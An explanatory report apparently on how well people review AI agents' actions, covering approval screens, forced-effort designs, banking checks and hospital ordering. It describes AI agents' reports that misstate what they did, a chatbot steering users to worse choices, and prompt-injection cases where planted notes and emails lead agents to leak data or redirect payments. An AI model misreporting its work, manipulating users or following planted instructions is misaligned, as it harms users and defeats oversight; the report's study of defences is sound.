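An experimenter could separate attention from these other causes by showing the same harmful step to some users in a plan and to others in a single prompt. If people still caught it more often in the plan, inattention at the prompt would be a much stronger explanation.

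Rates from code review are also hard to compare. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents approved them in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. They formally requested changes in only 11.2% of the earlier reviews and 5.6% of the later ones. More than half of the reviews ended in neither, an outcome that a permission prompt with two buttons doesn't offer, so approval rates far below 97% don't necessarily mean that these reviewers were stricter.

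### Careful with the code, less careful with the commands

Some developers who read an agent's code closely pay much less attention to the actions it takes while writing that code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, but 64 of them (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

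Reviewing an agent's code differs from approving its actions because those actions may leave no trace in the code. An agent could upload a customer list while fixing a bug, and the finished code would contain only the bug fix. A developer can also return to a code change later, but at an approval prompt they must predict what an action will do while in the middle of another task.

However, the 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type was much lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving without close review can also be sensible when the action is familiar or harmless, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask how often it led to an unsafe approval.

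Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, also reported less careful approval for six of the seven action types.

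Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people could equally be more inclined to inspect diffs. Only an experiment that gives a better display to some reviewers and not others can distinguish between these explanations.

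The respondents were volunteers, and screening for careless, duplicate and automated answers cut 583 submissions to 203. They also reported their own carefulness, which may not match what they do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

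Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. When someone reported checking more thoroughly than usual, they had usually spent longer on the task and were more likely to have caught the defect. People who generally rated themselves highly were not reliably more thorough than people who rated themselves low. Dissanayake and colleagues studied finished code rather than approval prompts, but their result weakens any comparison between self-described careful reviewers and everyone else, including the one behind the 61%.

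### How people decide

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

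Practitioners also use quick tests to decide which requests to check most carefully. The most common is whether the action changes anything. Some 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly everyone is more willing to let an agent read than write. Unexpected requests also lead 63.6% to check more carefully. People also consider whether the request fits the task and whether the agent is working in a contained environment. Some refuse whole categories of request, and 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights.

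These answers are hard to reconcile with the 910 testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. Practitioners may overstate how careful they are, or the testers may have been less careful than usual because the environment wasn't theirs. Some of the commands may also not have looked like the deletions and privilege requests that people say they watch for, but we can't check this without the list of commands.

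The tests are a reasonable way to ration attention. They work well when an agent asks to delete the C drive, as one interviewee's did, because the request is destructive and unexpected. A harmful action that resembles the task is much harder for them to catch. The payment to Harlow Supplies would get a second look because it changes something, but it fits the task and the reviewer has been expecting the bill. Only the account number is wrong, and a reviewer who is checking whether the request makes sense has little reason to compare that number with last month's.

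## Do exact arguments and visible consequences reduce wrong approvals?

A reviewer can't compare Harlow's account number with last month's unless both are on the screen. Experiments suggest that people approve fewer harmful actions when the screen shows more of the relevant facts. For AI agents, the main evidence is one small study, which gives much stronger support for showing a full set of facts than for showing the exact arguments alone. The experiments with agents displayed the details without making anyone open them, so they don't directly test an inspection step.

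### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

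The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. A second added the exact arguments. A third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of what the agent had done so far. The last screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequences.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision | Workload score |
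|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard six-item questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half when reviewers saw the ledger instead of the description. Wrong denials rose from 10 to 17, so reviewers may have become a little more reluctant to approve anything. But 37 of the 44 additional denials were of harmful requests, which general reluctance can't explain.

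For an inspection step, the most relevant comparison is between the description and the exact arguments, where unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 52, or 11.7 percentage points. A simple calculation shows how uncertain that figure is:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 120) ≈ 6.4 points

95% interval = 11.7 ± 1.96 × 6.4 ≈ −1 to 24 points

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 120 decisions as independent. Each person made six of them, and someone who trusts the agent is likely to approve several harmful requests. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 120 decisions would carry as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval would then run from about −6 to 29 points, so showing the exact arguments may have helped a great deal or not at all.

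The evidence is stronger for showing reviewers the larger set of facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower when reviewers saw the instructions and log than when they saw the description, and the same cautious calculation gives an interval of about 5 to 40 points.

It's hard to tell which of those facts helped, though, because the log screen added the user's instructions and the history together. The first two screens didn't show the instructions, so a reviewer could read a recipient's address without knowing that the user had ruled that recipient out. An accounts clerk usually knows her employer's payment rules already, so the exact arguments might be more useful to her than they were to these volunteers.

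The volunteers also caught more harmful requests than the arguments could have revealed. Only 40 of the 120 decisions on harmful requests involved local violations, where the call itself shows the problem. The other 80 involved cumulative violations, where the call looks fine. The group that saw exact arguments denied 68 harmful requests, so if every group saw the same mix, it denied at least 28 of the 80 whose arguments showed nothing wrong. That is at least 35%, compared with 10% of the legitimate requests. Something else must have made those requests look suspicious, perhaps the type of action. A competent attacker would try to avoid such hints.

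Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Their even split between harmful and legitimate requests also makes the ledger's drawback look smaller than it would be where harmful requests are rare. If only 10 of an office's 1,000 requests were harmful and the rates in the table still applied, replacing the description with the ledger would catch about 3 more harmful requests and wrongly deny about 58 more legitimate ones.

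### When every call looks correct

The main reason to show a reviewer more than the next call is that some violations build up over several calls. In the case of the auditor who was supposed to receive only summary totals, the agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and puts raw data in `report.csv`. Its request to email that file still looks ordinary.

If the same task runs on a day when nobody has planted anything, the file contains only totals, but the agent makes exactly the same call. A reviewer who sees only the call can't tell the two days apart. If she approves both times, the raw data gets out, and denying both times keeps the totals from the auditor. Making her open the arguments wouldn't help, because they are identical.

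Opening the file would help in this case, since raw rows look different from totals. It would help less if the agent had calculated the totals from records the user had forbidden it to use, because totals don't show which records they came from.

The Harlow payment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent had read an email about new bank details that morning and updated the supplier record itself. A reviewer who carefully compared the account in the payment with the account on file would find that they matched. She would need to know who had changed the record and on what evidence.

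On the approval screen, below the user's restriction, the ledger shows a notice of where the auditor's file came from. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the file's origin with the restriction.

The ledger may be better than the log, but the results are too uncertain to be sure. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model, ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The effect on legitimate approvals was also uncertain.

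The time saving was clearer, at about 5 seconds per decision, although its interval also came close to zero. The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

Participants in the study always saw correct statements about consequences. Real software would have to work out the consequences itself, so the team tested its monitor separately on scripted cases. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. If it misses a violation, the reviewer may see nothing wrong on the screen.

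When the monitor does detect a violation, human review may be unnecessary. In 120 runs with planted attacks, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 when the software approved everything, and in 6 when it blocked whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't resolve. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 of 120. Reviewers with the ledger still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests they saw, although those were different cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending reviewers only the requests the monitor can't resolve and telling them what evidence is missing, which seems a sensible use of their limited attention.

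The history on the screen has to come from recorded tool calls, because an agent's own account leaves most of them out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logs, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Omissions alone don't show dishonesty, since a useful summary leaves out routine steps. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Such reports would therefore help a reviewer least when the agent had done something unexpected. Agents wrote these reports at the end of sessions, so they may differ from the sentence an agent writes to request approval.

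Mitchell and colleagues recommend another way to show related actions together. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then presents all of it as one diff. A reviewer of the auditor task would see the raw rows added to `report.csv` alongside the request to send it. This works for file changes that can wait for review. The email to the auditor would have to wait until the reviewer had seen everything else.

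### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

A clear display can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants looked for errors in the agent's work, mostly after it had finished, and did not decide whether to allow a harmful action.

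In the first study, people missed small errors that changed the result. One person ordering a pizza and extras read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find.

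The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong or unsupported answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The process behind the Harlow payment is reasonable too, since an invoice arrived and the agent prepared to pay it.

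For the final study, the team added the checklist to the existing display and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Average time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s |
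| Average confidence, from 1 to 7, when the person missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Two more correct judgements out of 48 could easily be chance. The published averages also imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people had rejected with the old display. The new display made people faster and more confident, but it didn't help them find more errors.

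One possible cause is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's record of its reasoning. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Hossain and colleagues warn that their ledger could cause the same problem if it presented a wrong consequence as certain. They propose a further experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to measure how often reviewers notice the errors.

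The two teams' results are less contradictory than they look. Both of Magentic-UI's displays included the agent's full record, and participants could use the browser to check the answer themselves. This comparison resembles the one between the log and the ledger, where people had the same facts, better arranged. In both comparisons, people worked somewhat faster, and any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger improvement in Hossain and colleagues' study came from giving people facts they didn't have before.

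Hossain and colleagues also report that confidence was better calibrated with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, fell from 0.164 to 0.143 (lower is better). But the score also improves when people make more correct decisions. Someone whose stated confidence always equals their overall accuracy would score 0.174 at the 77.5% accuracy people had with the log, and 0.155 at the 80.8% they had with the ledger. Greater accuracy could therefore explain 0.019 of the 0.021 improvement, which leaves little evidence that the ledger helped people recognise their own mistakes.

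### Seeing a problem and stopping it

A reviewer may have the relevant fact on the screen and still not act on it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four strategies to supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

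The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people didn't improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. This is consistent with the idea that reviewing a plan well leaves fewer bad commands to catch later, but it gives no reason to expect people to catch those commands more easily.

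Participants' comments to the researchers suggest why. Being able to intervene wasn't enough, because people also had to recognise that a decision was needed. "Account ending 7730" is accurate but looks like any other account number, while "CHANGED TODAY" gives the reviewer a reason to stop. A designer who adds an inspection step therefore has to decide which details to include and what will stand out when the reviewer opens them.

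### What bank customers notice

Online banks were asking customers to check the exact details of a payment long before AI agents could make payments. Malware on a customer's computer can change the account number in a transfer, so the bank sends the details it received to the customer's phone, where a careful customer can spot the change.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, concluded that this kind of check stopped some attacks but not others. They had people make transfers at a simulated bank using codes sent by text message. Each message also contained the account number, which the researchers sometimes altered. According to Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security*, 21% of the attacks succeeded when they changed five or more digits, and 61% when they changed only one.

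The result for the obvious change is the better guide for invoice 4471, because a thief usually can't choose an account number one digit away from the supplier's. If that result carried over, about four in five reviewers would notice the wrong account. But the bank customers knew which number they meant to pay, while a reviewer who approves an agent's payment may never have seen Harlow's account number and so would not recognize a wrong one.

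People also need to compare the payment with a source that the attacker hasn't changed. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same approval method as with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and displayed the false details on the bank's confirmation page. A majority of customers didn't check the payment at all, and many others checked it against that page instead of the invoice, so the details matched.

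A reviewer would make the equivalent mistake with an agent by comparing the tool call with the agent's description of it. If a planted email had misled the agent, both could contain the thief's bank account. The records of the 11 earlier payments to Harlow are a better reference, provided the agent can't edit them.

Customers with a technical background, and those who had used several approval methods, were less likely to fall for the attack. That is mildly encouraging for software teams, whose reviewers are technical, but accounts departments can't rely on their reviewers having the same advantage.

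Research on login approvals gives some support for asking people to compare two values. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2024) reports that phone prompts asking users to compare a code before approving a login were more secure than standard approve-or-deny prompts. It also recommends clearer visual cues and user education, because people still needed to get better at detecting attacks. These users only have to decide whether two short codes match, whereas a payment reviewer who finds that two account numbers differ may still have to work out whether the supplier has really changed banks.

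Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, objected to relying on customers to check transaction details, arguing that this makes customers process the same information twice and turns them into an unnecessary risk. In their scheme, customers enter the critical details themselves, a form of forced effort.

### Displaying the details or making people open them

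Hossain and colleagues put the exact arguments on the screen. Reviewers could open the evidence behind a consequence, but they could also approve without opening it. The Magentic-UI participants could click through to screenshots and websites but didn't have to. These studies therefore measure what people do with available information, while an inspection step also has to get people to look at it.

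There is reason to think that many reviewers would skip optional details. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. People may also not realise when they are paying less attention. In an initial study by Dissanayake and colleagues of 12 people's everyday use of AI, participants could describe having paid less attention but didn't always recognise it at the time. A compulsory step doesn't depend on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped.

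The text-message experiment by AlZomai and colleagues comes closest to testing compulsory opening. Customers had to open a message to get their code, and the same message contained the account number. Some attacks still succeeded, which shows that people can open the right information, copy what they need, and miss the part that matters. The experiment can't show how much the compulsion helped, because it had no comparison group who could approve the payment without opening the message.

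A direct test of compulsory inspection would give every reviewer the same requests, with the exact arguments in a closed panel, and require only some reviewers to open the panel before approving. None of these studies made that comparison. *AI Watchdog* (2026) used a similar design to study warnings about manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations. Two groups received reflection questions written by the same software under the same instructions, but one group had to type a response before continuing, while the other could dismiss the question.

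The results from Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the benefit might be. Compulsion can only help people who would otherwise leave the panel closed:

gain in catch rate ≈ share who would not open the panel × (catch rate with arguments − catch rate without)

If half the reviewers would otherwise leave the panel closed, and seeing the arguments is worth 11.7 points, requiring everyone to open it would gain about 6 points. The gain would be smaller if people who had to open the panel closed it again without reading, and larger if the panel contained something more revealing than the arguments, such as Harlow's payment history. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gain, an experiment would need about 1,100 harmful requests in each group. With six harmful requests per person, that is about 190 people per group, compared with Hossain and colleagues' 20, and the number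 needed rises after allowing for repeated decisions by the same person.

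## Does making the reviewer wait, type or give reasons help?

Unlike opening a panel, a ten-second wait or a box for typing a reason doesn't show the reviewer Harlow's bank account, so whether either helps depends on what the reviewer does with the extra time. In experiments, requiring extra effort has made people follow fewer bad suggestions from an AI, but the effect is uneven. In one case, requiring a written reply had no measurable effect beyond that of a plain warning.

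*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each AI suggestion. Instead, they form a general view of how good the AI is and apply it to whatever comes next. A reviewer whose agent has paid 200 invoices correctly will probably approve the next one without much thought. The case for making her wait, type or give a reason first is that she can no longer approve it straight away.

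Even when she can't approve quickly, the reviewer may not know where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-second wait makes half of the hasty reviewers think about the Harlow payment, and that one in ten of those compares the account with earlier payments. The wait would stop 5% of the frauds that hasty reviewers would otherwise let through. The rest might spend their ten seconds confirming that Harlow is a real supplier and that an invoice was due, both of which are true.

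### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested forced effort on 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested removing something already low in them.

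In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other designs were meant to make them think. In one, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked for it. Another version had no AI.

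When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people responded as follows:

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Made a different mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forced effort (three designs combined) | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

The first column matters most for someone approving an agent's actions, because a reviewer only has to refuse the wrong account, not supply the right one. Forced effort reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points. But people with no AI still chose correctly much more often. Forced effort recovered a little under half of the correct answers lost to wrong suggestions.

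The benefit was less clear when people had to correctly choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. They followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full 26% of the time when they were forced to make an effort and 30% when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forced effort also did not improve overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it may have hurt a little when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, but that estimate is too rough to rely on.

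Even a small increase in wrongful denials would matter in an office where 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A 16-point gain in the share of harmful requests caught would stop one or two more of them, while denying another 1% of the legitimate requests would wrongly stop about ten.

People rated the forced-effort designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. A stronger pattern was that people who trusted or liked the system they had used more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could easily end up with one that helps reviewers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

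The three forced-effort designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer deciding first over waiting. The click-to-see design is also hard to apply to approvals, because a reviewer has to see the action she is approving. In the experiment, anyone who never clicked never saw the wrong suggestion and could match it only by coincidence.

### Typing a reply to a warning

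A designer might expect a written answer to make people think harder than a wait does. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer ten of their choices, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. When separate software detected steering, a cartoon dog barked and asked a reflection question. Thirty people could dismiss the question, and another 30 had to answer it in writing.

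People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations with no warning, 53.7% with the dismissable question and 63.0% with the required reply. Only the dismissable question was reliably better than no warning.

The 9.3-point gap between the two kinds of question could be chance. The published spread of scores gives a rough idea of the uncertainty:

standard error = √(20.9² ÷ 30 + 19.0² ÷ 30) ≈ 5.2 points

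95% interval = 9.3 ± 2 × 5.2 ≈ −1 to 20 points

Requiring a typed reply may have raised the share of the steering that people followed by as much as 20 points, or lowered it by about 1 point. The groups were too small to show that typing did harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely.

One reason may be that the software accepted any text, so "ok" was enough to continue. People also had to reply often. The published error rates imply about 13 warnings per person over 28 turns, including about 4 when the researchers had planned no steering. After a few pointless questions, people might naturally type anything to close the box.

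*AI Watchdog* suggests two other explanations, both untested. Writing a reply may use up attention that people need for examining the chatbot's message, or people may talk themselves into following the recommendation. A finance reviewer who has to give a reason could also talk herself into approving a payment. She might type "Regular supplier, invoice due", which is true and takes a few seconds, and then feel surer about paying.

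### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced effort on the plan an AI shows before or alongside its results, which is closer to an agent's work. They gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. For each job, the AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

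Before giving feedback, one group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in it, from a list or in their own words. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the people who considered what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between the two groups was significant but small (0.19 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1). But neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed", so the comparison doesn't establish that looking for assumptions was better than no exercise. The paper's abstract calls the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing overreliance, which is true only of the ranking. Participants thought the what-if questions were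 more helpful.

A second analysis in the same paper contradicts the raw results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the "Proceed" group. This analysis also reverses the raw ranking of the four groups, and gives higher accuracy on the faulty plans, where raw accuracy was lower. If the statistical model was accidentally predicting inaccurate feedback, that would explain all of these contradictions. This is only a guess, and until someone settles it, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking such questions.

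### Is it the work or the wait?

If people mainly need time to think, a countdown should work as well as a question, and it would be easier to build. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is encouraging, but it came before the AI's suggestion. Participants had only the photograph to consider, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form their own answer and then check the AI's against it. A countdown on an approve button usually starts after the reviewer has read what the agent wants to do, when she is less likely to come up with an independent answer.

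Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate work from waiting. In their experiment, 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week and then judged eight AI-written passages on the same subject, half of which contained an error. They had no AI help with the judging. The groups differed in the help they had received with the essay:

- One group could ask a chatbot to write text for them from the start.
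- A second group could get guidance from the chatbot at any time, but it would write text for them only after they had stated a position and a supporting argument.
- A third group had the same guidance, and the writing feature unlocked after the same delay as for a matched person in the second group, whatever they had written by then.
- A fourth group had no AI.

| Writing feature available | Average time judging passages | Flawed passages spotted | Flaws spotted and correctly classified |
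|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 22.2 min | 49% | 38% |
| After stating an argument | 17.4 min | 49% | 44% |
| After a matched delay | 20.3 min | 53% | 45% |

The middle column of percentages is calculated from the published figures. People who first had to state an argument judged the passages faster than either of the other groups, but they didn't spot significantly more errors. The speed is useful, but it wouldn't reduce unsafe approvals. This group didn't save time overall either, because they had spent nearly five minutes longer on their essays than people with immediate access.

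People who had to state an argument were better at classifying the flaws they spotted. They correctly said whether a flaw was a misreported fact or a bad inference 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the delay group and 78% for people with immediate access. The difference between the argument and delay groups fell just short of significance.

Su and colleagues' comparison with waiting has problems, partly because they recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Of its 94 members, 34 submitted their essays without having received the writing feature, 14 of them because of a timer fault. Members could also write and ask the chatbot for guidance during the delay, so the comparison is between compulsory and optional effort. It provides little evidence about someone who only watches a countdown.

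A wait can also give people false confidence. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote all the answers, but people who waited only 2 seconds rated them less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer. Participants often took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay made no difference to logged behaviour, such as how often people wrote new prompts.

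A reviewer who sees a countdown before paying Harlow might similarly assume that the software is checking the account. The screen should make clear that it isn't. A longer countdown may not help either. Tan and colleagues cite older usability research in which attention drifts after about 10 seconds, and people are likely to switch to something else at around 15. A reviewer might therefore spend a longer wait reading her email instead of checking the payment.

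### Effort spent on the right evidence

These results seem to depend more on what each step made people look at than on how much effort it took. A step appears to help when it is hard to complete without using evidence that might contradict the AI. This is an inference from experiments that used very different tasks and didn't vary that feature on its own.

People had to study the photograph to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the photograph showed the food the AI had missed. People could reply to the cartoon dog without opening the hotel listings that would have exposed the bad recommendation. Identifying an assumption required reading a particular step of the plan, but people could answer the what-if question largely from imagination. Stating an argument about the working week required thought about the subject, but not about the errors in the passages people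 would see later. In Chen and Gero's chatbot study, too, effort helped when people directed it at the response itself.

The 30-second wait fits this inference less well. It didn't require people to get any information from the photograph, yet the results don't show that it worked any worse than making them decide first. Perhaps people studied the photograph because they had nothing else to do. Or perhaps the inference is wrong, and hiding the AI's answer for a while helps instead. That would favour making the reviewer decide first.

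How easy it is to check probably matters too. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If that holds for approvals, showing Harlow's previous account beside the new one would be better than making the reviewer look for it.

For invoice 4471, "Why is this payment proper?" is a poor question because the reviewer can answer it from the agent's description, just as she can copy a fraudster's digits from the prompt. "Which account did we pay last time?" is better because she has to look at the payment history, and the software can check her answer. "Who at Harlow confirmed the change, and on what number?" is better than both, although the software can't tell whether she made the call. Some security dialogs and hospital ordering systems already make people interact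 with a key detail before they can continue.

A company could test the inference by asking two groups of reviewers to type four digits of the account number before approving a payment. One group would copy them from the payment under review and the other from the last payment to the same supplier. Both groups would do the same typing, so if only the second group caught more changed accounts, the evidence from the earlier payment would explain the improvement.

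### Who benefits

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues report that forced effort helped people high in this trait more. Their figures for the questions where the AI was wrong give a more mixed picture:

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove | 9% → 26% | 8% → 29% |
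| Ingredient and its replacement | 3% → 6% | 2% → 11% |

The second figure in each cell is the result with forced effort. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. People who enjoy thinking benefited more only in the harder, two-part decision, where the other group's improvement could be chance. Forced effort might therefore still help a reviewer who dislikes thinking hard to notice a changed account number, but help her less when she has to work out what a long command will do.

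*AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions that found some evidence of a similar divide. Three kinds of forced effort failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people more familiar with AI tools were less likely to change their rating of the AI's work after the exercise. Surprisingly, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking were also less likely to change theirs. They may have judged the work more carefully the first time and had less reason to change their minds.

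This research may leave out the people a company most hopes an approval step will change. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. That was reasonable, since those people apparently weren't doing the task, but a company can't exclude reviewers who click without looking.

### From judging advice to approving actions

Participants in these experiments didn't authorise actions with real consequences. They chose ingredients for hypothetical meals, commented on drafts or judged passages of text, and no one had to pay for the worse hotel. A reviewer responsible for 48,200 dollars might already be more careful, so forcing her to make an effort might help less. But she might also take the required step more seriously than a paid volunteer would.

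Participants in the meal experiment could often answer without AI, choosing the right ingredient about half the time. A finance reviewer is in a similar position if she has the purchase order and can enter the payee and amount before seeing the agent's payment. But a reviewer approving a shell command she couldn't have written has no answer of her own to enter first.

The AI also made frequent errors, in a quarter of the meal suggestions, three of the five plans and half of the passages, so participants who checked carefully often found one. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, with 13 questions for each design. An accounts clerk might do the same exercise several hundred times before she sees her first changed account.

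## What happened when hospitals added steps to electronic orders?

Hospital doctors do something similar every day when they order drugs, scans and blood tests on a computer. They occasionally enter an order for the wrong patient, and these mistakes leave a trace in the records. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* puts the rate below 1 in 1,000 orders, which could still mean about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States. The rate may reach 2 in 1,000 in emergency departments, where a doctor may be looking after several patients at once.

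Placing electronic orders in a hospital resembles approving an AI agent's actions. In both, a trained person confirms consequential actions on a screen many times a day, and almost all of them are fine. Hospitals have added clicks, delays, retyping and second checkers to the ordering process, and researchers have measured the effects among staff treating real patients. The comparison is weaker because the doctor, unlike someone reviewing an AI's proposal, wrote the order herself and knows which patient she meant it for.

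### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Voluntary reports give a biased count of wrong-patient orders, so *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used ordering records instead. If a doctor places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for another patient within the next 10, the first order was probably for the wrong patient. The team called this a retract-and-reorder event. They checked 223 of these events and found that 170 (76%) involved an order for the wrong patient. Using the same pattern, they estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009.

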